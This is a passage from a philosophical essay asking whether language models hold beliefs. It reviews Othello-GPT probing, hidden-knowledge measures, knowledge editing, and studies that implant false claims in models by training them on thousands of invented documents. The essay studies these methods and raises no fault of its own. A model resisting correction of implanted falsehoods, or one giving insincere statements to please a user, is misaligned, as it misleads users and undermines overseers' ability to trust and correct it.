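Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the library comparison against one objection and then raise another. The first objection is that a photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because its words come from an author who was writing about him, but a language model produces sentences that nobody has written. Lederman and Mahowald reply that new sentences can have derived meaning too. For example, a program might take "Shakespeare was born in 1564", replace the name with another from its texts, and print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it means something because its words and structure both come from people who meant something by them.

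Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, a model behind ChatGPT, to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played an important part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the reaction after the Reign of Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him that before, so its reference could not have come from the training text.

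Perhaps the output's meaning came from other people. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that it came from those who rated the model's outputs in training, because they expect models without such training to manage the task as well. They also doubt that it came from the builders, since another team could build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are. The person who typed the request does not seem essential either, because a random text generator could have produced the same request by chance. They think the reader is the most promising candidate, but a reader can also make sense of meaningless word-shaped marks that the wind has left in sand.

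A simpler explanation would be that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's, the success of this explanation is evidence that the model has intentions and beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that language models have beliefs.

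The increase may be small. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone gives interpretationism a 20 percent chance of being true. If interpretationism is true, the new names raise the probability that the model has beliefs from 30 percent to 60. If it is false, that probability stays at 10 percent. The overall probability then rises from 14 percent to 20.

The example is also less clear than it seems. In the model's output, Marion Starlight wrote a famous pamphlet supporting the third estate, the French commoners. The best-known pamphlet of that kind was by Emmanuel Sieyès, who survived the Revolution, so the model may have mixed up two people. Stories and riddles also often give real people made-up names, and a system that fills gaps might have learned to do the same. Still, no library can invent a name and then use it consistently, so the example counts against a literal version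 of the comparison.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that a model's outputs mean nothing because there are no intentions behind them. They also hold that people can still gain knowledge by reading the outputs as if a competent speaker had produced them.

### Maps, encyclopedias and a pot of water

Goddu and colleagues think that no answers could show that a language model knows anything. People use maps to find their way and abacuses to calculate, but a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. Goddu and colleagues regard language models as tools of the same sort, which perform our tasks and have none of their own. In effect, they set the initial odds that a model is a knower at zero, so multiplying those odds by 512 still gives zero.

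The comparison with maps probably does not justify this conclusion. People breed and train guide dogs to perform tasks for their owners, but a guide dog may well know the way home. Goddu and colleagues could answer that a dog is a living thing with needs of its own. That is a real difference, but they would then have to show that only something with such needs can know anything.

They also argue that predicting is different from understanding causes. Someone who repeatedly sees colored light on a wall turn green, yellow and red can predict the next color without realizing that there is a traffic light outside. In their view, no amount of prediction provides the idea of making something happen, which people acquire through their own and others' actions. The example shows that prediction does not require an understanding of causes, but it doesn't rule out that a system could learn about causes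 while learning to predict text, since much of that text describes what people did and what happened as a result. A person can learn from a manual what would stop a traffic light without ever touching one, although that person has acted on many other things.

Shanahan's position is milder than it first seemed. *Talking About Large Language Models* compares a bare model to an encyclopedia, which contains knowledge but does not literally know anything. Shanahan writes that such a model does not "really" know anything, and some readers took this to mean that a chatbot is just a text predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy", because a system's training task does not fully describe what the system does. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about a hundred-dollar bill, which is made of linen and cotton but is still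 worth a hundred dollars.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading and regrets the wording that encouraged it. The claim that models do not literally have beliefs was shorthand for saying that it is not always appropriate to use the word "belief" of a model as we would of a person. Shanahan still finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. But the word becomes more appropriate as these larger systems gain abilities such as holding a conversation, taking in images, searching the web and controlling a robot. Many chatbots can already look at photographs and search the web, so by this standard the word suits them better than it suits a bare model.

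Shanahan uses a pot of water to illustrate what a simple chatbot lacks. A person asked whether the pot is full can go and look, but a chatbot that only exchanges text cannot. Nobody has written down whether this pot is full at this moment, so a store of old answers would allow at best a guess. But a float connected to a dial could reliably indicate the correct answer, just as a track can indicate that a fox passed last night. A correct answer therefore does not show that its source has a belief about the pot. Unlike the dial, the person who looks can also fill the pot, warn the cook or find out who emptied it.

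## Language models as a test case

Researchers can read every number inside a language model while it runs, and can change any of them to see what happens. So we can use more than a model's answers to judge whether it is like a dictionary. Researchers can look for states that the model itself uses and test how those states connect with its other information. Most experiments so far used models much smaller than the chatbots of 2026, so the results are better evidence of what such networks can do than of what any particular chatbot does.

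### A board game inside a network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player encloses a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the player flips the enclosed discs to their own color. Every move must flip at least one disc, so the legal moves depend on the colors of all the discs on the board, which keep changing.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the same general type as ChatGPT on lists of Othello moves. The lists gave the network, Othello-GPT, only the names of the squares where players put discs. They did not include the rules, or the information that there was a board or that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with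 93 percent for an untrained network. Memorization alone does not explain this result, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are small programs like the classifiers that neuroscientists use on brain scans. A probe takes the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, and guesses whether each square is black, white or empty. Linear probes work like those classifiers, while nonlinear probes can combine the activations in more complicated ways. At the seventh of the network's eight layers, the probes made these errors:

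| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.7% | 26.2% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.8% | 11.4% |
| Trained on random games | 22.2% | 1.7% |

The activations of the network in the last row carry information about the board. But a successful probe may show only what an onlooker can decode. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain that a capable probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and then compute the board, using rules of Othello that it learned during its own training.

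The poor results for the untrained network make this less likely, but training might simply have made the list of moves easier to recover. Reading the board with a simpler probe would be better evidence, because a simpler probe can do less of the computation itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a later study of the same network, found linear representations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy. However easily the board can be decoded, researchers still have to change the activations to find out whether the network uses them.

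### Changing the board from inside

Li and colleagues did this too. Suppose the moves so far have left a white disc on E6. They adjusted the activations, which we can call x, until the probe read the disc as black and every other square as before. Each adjustment followed the rule

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. Later layers could partly restore the original board from information that the change had not reached, so Li and colleagues repeated the procedure at each of them. Then they compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

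They tried this on 1,000 positions that can arise in play. The network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered boards, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. After the change, the average was 0.12. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training games could not have included those positions, so the network must have been using something that works like a board.

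This result bears on three criteria that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed for representation in language models. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state can misrepresent the feature. The probes address the first criterion, and the changed predictions address the second. The third is satisfied because the altered network treats E6 as black, although the moves it has received put a white disc there. Dretske's rat is in a similar position when an experimenter stimulates its brain in the dark.

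Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a similar account. It measures information as a reduction in uncertainty, much as Dretske did, but requires that the information enable robust behavior, meaning behavior that holds up under small changes in circumstances. The state carrying the information must also play a part in the mechanism that produces this behavior. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but doesn't represent the ink, because nothing people do when navigating by the map depends on that information. Yetman argues that language models have representations, but leaves open whether any of them are beliefs.

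A skeptic can accept all this and still say it shows little about the world outside the game. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello are a kind of grammar, which allows some sequences of moves and not others. The random games had no players or discs, only a program that generated moves. Goldstein and Levinstein also report a finding that Othello-GPT computes its next move from the position using thousands of separate rules of thumb rather than a few general principles. This would make its processing less like reasoning, but the rules of thumb would still use information about the board.

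Researchers have found similar states in models of ordinary language. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, probes can read the locations of cities and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2, which was trained only on text. They also describe a test for whether a model uses a representation of grammatical number. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If an experimenter changes the state for "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely than "apples", the model was using that state.

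Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a pattern of activity in the chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet that occurs in response to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and descriptions of it in many languages. The pattern is strongest only when the bridge itself is the subject, so it is not just a response to bridges or landmarks in general. When researchers amplified it, the model brought every conversation around to the bridge, answering "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

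Beckmann and Queloz note a continuing dispute over whether the method that finds such patterns sometimes picks up statistical artifacts. The amplification experiment makes it unlikely that the Golden Gate Bridge pattern is one. But beliefs are about propositions, such as that the bridge is closed, and this pattern stands only for the bridge. Experiments on facts are therefore more relevant.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot give

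Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography, with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained a small language model on these biographies until it could reproduce them almost perfectly. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people. It learned those answers, but it answered only 9.7 percent of the questions about the other half correctly, even though it had learned their biographies just as well. Larger models and more than a thousand passes through the biographies did not solve the problem.

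Accuracy rose to 96.6 percent when the training text contained five biographies of each person, each with different wording and sentence order. Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why the extra biographies helped even though they contained no new facts. In the first model, a probe could identify a person's employer only 2 percent of the time until the model reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the earlier sentences in the biography rather than to the person, as if it had learned that someone with this birthday who went to this university works at Meta. In the second model, the probe could identify nearly all six facts as soon as the person's name appeared.

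The first model did best on birth dates, answering 33 percent correctly, which supports this explanation because the birth date always came straight after the name.

The first model was much like a printed page. It contained every fact, but a user could get them only by supplying the beginning of the text and letting the model continue. The second model used the same facts to answer questions about people who had not appeared in its training questions. The two models had the same design, so whether a language model is like a book may depend partly on how people train it. A skeptic can still point out that a database indexed by name would also pass this test. Someone who believes a fact can use it in many ways besides retrieving it on request.

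Models may also contain information that almost never affects what they say. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define how well a model knows the answer to a question by comparing scores for right and wrong answers:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

If a question has one right answer and eight wrong ones, and the right answer outscores six of the wrong ones, K is 6/8, or 0.75. K depends on the source of the scores. Gekhman and colleagues compared external scores, such as the probability the model gives each answer, with an internal score from a linear classifier that reads the model's activations. They trained the classifier on other questions so that it could not have learned the answers itself.

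Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were tested on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book or whom a certain person married. On average, K was 40 percent higher when measured by the internal score than by the best external one, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 9 percent of the questions, the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

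Gekhman and colleagues call this "hidden knowledge", but their results don't show that the model itself uses the information the classifier finds. If knowledge requires the ability to use information to guide one's actions, as in the definition Paul takes from Stalnaker, then the model probably does not know the answers it never gives. Kate, who panicked in her history exam, was in nearly the opposite position, because the information she had stored did produce her answer. Gekhman and colleagues also used the classifier to choose among a model's many answers, which improved accuracy by 12 percent relative to the model's usual answers. This shows that the information is useful, but the researchers, rather than the model, connected it to the output.

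### Changing one fact and checking others

Since beliefs combine freely, changing one should change many others. Researchers can test this by editing a fact in a model. In one experiment that Budding discusses, they changed a few of a model's internal settings so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin instead of Paris. Its output then also placed the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Budding regards such results as preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge of a rule requires more than behaving as though one followed it, because an internal structure must cause the behavior, but the rule need not be written down as it would be in a database.

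The Brandenburg Gate was a favorable example. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested more systematically whether an edit carries over to related facts. If the tower is in Berlin, for example, it is also in Germany, and the river nearest to it is no longer the Seine. They found that the leading editing methods often failed to make these changes, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that results were worst on questions that need two steps of reasoning, and that performance falls further as the number of steps grows. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead describes fitting the new fact into the model's existing chains of reasoning as the hardest part.

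If editing one fact in a model leaves related facts unchanged, the fault may lie with the editing, and the model's facts need not be isolated from one another like entries in a dictionary. If a surgeon altered a few of someone's brain cells so that she said "Berlin" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, we would not expect her other beliefs about Paris to adjust, or conclude that her original beliefs had been isolated.

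*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this second explanation. The researchers tried to make Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, believe 24 false claims, usually one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods: stating the claim persuasively in the prompt, editing the model's parameters directly, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true. The edited models did badly in nearly every test, but the models trained on documents often did well. So the same model could integrate a new claim when it learned it from varied text.

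In some indirect tests, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery's kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Both the prompt and the documents usually led the model to apply the false claim in these tasks, except when the claim was absurd.

Slocum and colleagues challenged the models by telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or by having another model argue against them for four turns. Models given the claim only in a prompt often abandoned it, while those trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers.

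Slocum and colleagues count this resistance as a sign of deep belief. It does help distinguish belief from playing along, but beliefs should also respond to evidence. A baker who refused to reconsider 450°F whatever anyone told her would be stubborn, and printed text can't respond to argument at all. The model had been trained on 40,000 documents supporting the claim, so a short argument with a single opponent might not be a good enough reason to abandon it. A more informative test would be whether the model's confidence falls as good contrary evidence accumulates.

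The model's inconsistency is harder to defend. After training on documents that falsely said gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used this law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the mistakes in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Unlike the visitors who tremble on a glass walkway they know to be safe, the model was inconsistent within a single kind of activity, answering questions about physics. This makes it doubtful that the model had any one belief about gravity.

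Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones, and it generally classified the implanted claims as true. They trained a stricter probe specifically to detect implanted falsehoods, and it found most of them but missed the most plausible ones. The model did not necessarily disbelieve the claims this probe found. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal text does, and the probe may have picked up traces of this.

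In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to separate believing a claim from going along with it. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false claims, with the relevant claim in a special tag before each document. Then they put new false claims in the tag and asked the model questions. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. The model met this standard 9 percent of the time before the training, 65 percent after training on 100 claims, and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

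Sutradhar and Roger also looked for hidden disbelief. They translated the activations in the middle of the network into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were common when the original model processed a false claim in the tag, but in the trained model they were no more common for false claims than for true ones. This suggests that the trained model was not treating the false claims as false while saying otherwise. But it gave up such claims under pressure more readily than models trained on a single claim.

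Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only "behaves as if it believes". This caution is justified, because a model that accepts whatever appears in a tag resembles the woman who accepts whatever is in her pocket dictionary. They also rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate in several tests but made the tests less trustworthy, because the model had been trained on very similar tasks.

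### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a state in a language model should meet before we call it belief-like. Accuracy requires the state to generally match the truth on subjects where the model ought to be well informed. Coherence requires that the model not represent both a statement and its denial as true. Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across different subjects, and use requires the representation to affect what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none of these is a safe guide by itself.

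None of these experiments tests all four standards on the same states. The internal score for facts that a model never states is accurate, but no one has shown that the model uses it. Othello-GPT uses its internal board, but only for a single game, so it can hardly be tested for uniformity across subjects. The model with two views of gravity used a claim without treating it coherently. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements also worked on implanted claims, which is some evidence of uniformity, but Slocum and colleagues did not alter the states it read to see whether the model's answers would change.

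Even people don't fully meet these demanding standards. Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for something that comes in degrees, which suits the evidence better than a yes-or-no test would. A dictionary does well on accuracy and reasonably well on coherence, but fails completely on use.

### Do language models act?

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire require. They think the question matters to moral status because, on one important account, being harmed involves having one's desires frustrated, though consciousness may be required too.

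Goldstein and Levinstein reach the first conclusion by comparing the experiments with the main philosophical theories of representation. Probes show that models carry information, and interventions show that this information has effects. Theories that require a history of selection, like Millikan's, are the hardest to satisfy. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training provides such a history because it keeps the settings that reduce prediction errors. Unlike natural selection, which works on random mutations, training changes the settings in a direction calculated to reduce error, but they doubt that this difference matters.

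A critic can answer that training selects states for predicting text, not for being right about the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means to predicting text. Representing the physics, for example, would help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook. This is persuasive for textbooks, but where the text contains popular mistakes, a state whose function is to predict what people write would fulfil that function by repeating them.

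Another objection draws on the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that nobody believes something unless they can give it up in response to strong contrary evidence. A chatbot's settings normally stay fixed after training, so it may seem unable to change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do adjust within a conversation, for example by accepting a correction, though the adjustment is lost afterward. They suggest that a model might therefore have passing beliefs in its activations, while the lasting information in its settings would not count as belief. This is almost the reverse of the human case, where most beliefs are stored and out of mind.

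The strongest reason for doubt, in their view, is instability. A small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave quite differently, which makes it hard to see one set of goals behind the behavior. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or perhaps the model has one constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and its changing statements are insincere. Both are possible, but they make the theory harder to test because almost any behavior would fit one or the other.

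New evidence comes from agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as code editors and web browsers. A coding agent may break a large job into parts, write a plan, change several files, run tests, and try something else when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that it is natural to say that such an agent believes the program has a certain fault and wants to fix it.

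Bennett's test supports this description. An agent faced with a failing program might read the error message, search for similar errors, undo its last change, or add a line to find out what the program is doing. These actions have little in common except that each would help if the agent's information about the program were true. They can also be described as products of a single process, predicting the next token, but that description doesn't help anyone foresee which file the agent will open next. By contrast, we can predict which route a navigation program will select by finding the one with the smallest total time. So an agent passes Bennett's test much more clearly than the navigation program does.

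Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. First, the agent's goals come from the user. This looks like the weakest of the three, because employees also pursue goals set by others, and a person can have beliefs about a task without having chosen it. It may be a better reason to doubt that the agent has desires than to doubt that it has beliefs. Second, the agents they describe start each session with no memory of earlier ones. That would prevent them from forming a lasting view of the world, but not from having beliefs during a task. An agent that can write files could also leave notes for later sessions, which would put it in a position like Otto's.

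Their third reason is again the problem of instability. An agent's behavior reflects its pre-training, its fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's request, and these may not add up to a coherent set of goals. Long tasks test this better than short conversations do, because an agent that lost track of its goal whenever the wording changed could hardly finish a long task. Success is evidence of some stability, at least for as long as the task lasts. It does not show that the agent would act on the same information in a different task or if the request were worded differently. Goldstein and Levinstein recommend studying how far models' strategies in games change with the prompt, and researchers could do the same with agents. They could tell an agent during one task, for example, that a certain file is out of date, and see whether it also takes account of this when it writes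 a report, answers a colleague's question or plans the next day's work.
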